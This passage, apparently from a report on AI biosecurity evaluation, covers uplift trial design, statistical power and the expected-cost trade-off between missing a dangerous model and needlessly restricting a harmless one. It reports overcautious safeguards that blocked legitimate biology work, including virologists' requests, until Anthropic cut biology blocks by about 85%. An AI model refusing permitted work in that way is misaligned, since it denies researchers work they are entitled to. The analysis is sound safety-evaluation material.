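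An equivalence test can also mislead when the task is too hard. Only 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm completed the task in the laboratory trial, so by the usual approximation the upper limit on uplift is just under 5 percentage points. The trial would have passed a test with a 5-point margin because so few people could do the task, even though its results could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. The margin therefore has to suit the success rate researchers expect, and a positive control should show that useful help would have made a difference.

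The extrapolation premise is the hardest to defend. Attackers may practise for months, use better tools or choose a pathway that nobody tested. The best response is to design the trial to favour uplift, with trained participants, generous time and no safeguards. If uplift is small even then, most real users will probably gain less. The conclusion should still have an expiry date. Gupta and colleagues expect that researchers will have to recalibrate their scoring and thresholds as models improve.

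The decision premise is about values as much as evidence. A developer could prove that uplift is below 5 points, and a critic could accept the proof but still think 5 points is too many. For an attack that might kill thousands, the critic may be right. The developer can reply that withholding the model also does harm, so the two sides need to compare the harm of releasing a model that should be withheld with the harm of withholding one that should be released.

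### Weighing a missed danger against needless restriction

Zieky and Perie give the example of a test for airline pilots, where passing someone who should fail is clearly worse than failing someone who should pass. They add that if one kind of mistake did no harm, nobody would need a cut score. By the same reasoning, if restricting a harmless model had no downside, developers should restrict every model.

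Suppose that p is the probability that a model is dangerous, D is the cost of releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and N is the cost of needlessly restricting a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected cost when:

p > N / (N + D)

If failing to restrict a dangerous model is as bad as restricting a safe one, restriction makes sense only when the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If failing to restrict a dangerous model is 50 times as bad, restriction makes sense whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%.

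A trial's result changes p by an amount that depends on the trial's power. Suppose experts initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and the trial would wrongly flag a harmless model 5% of the time. A null result from a trial with 90% power lowers p to about 1.2%, which is below the 2% line, so release is reasonable. A null result from a trial with 36% power, which is what the laboratory trial had to detect an odds ratio of 2, lowers p only to about 7%. The developer should then keep the restrictions, even though both trials found "no significant uplift".

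Someone who thinks a missed danger is only ten times as bad would put the line at about 9% and release the model after either trial. The arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement, and estimates of p and D are very uncertain for events as rare as mass-casualty attacks. But writing the numbers down at least shows whether two people disagree about the evidence or about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

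Needless restriction does harm, especially in biology, where people working on vaccines and people planning an attack may ask similar questions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they could still affect a small group, such as virologists, much more often. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology, where legitimate research overlaps most with misuse.

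Developers can also make restrictions less of a burden by varying them from user to user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer of those safeguards. This makes a strict threshold for the public version easier to justify, because legitimate researchers lose less. It also makes vetting applicants part of the safety case, because an attacker who passes gets the less restricted model.
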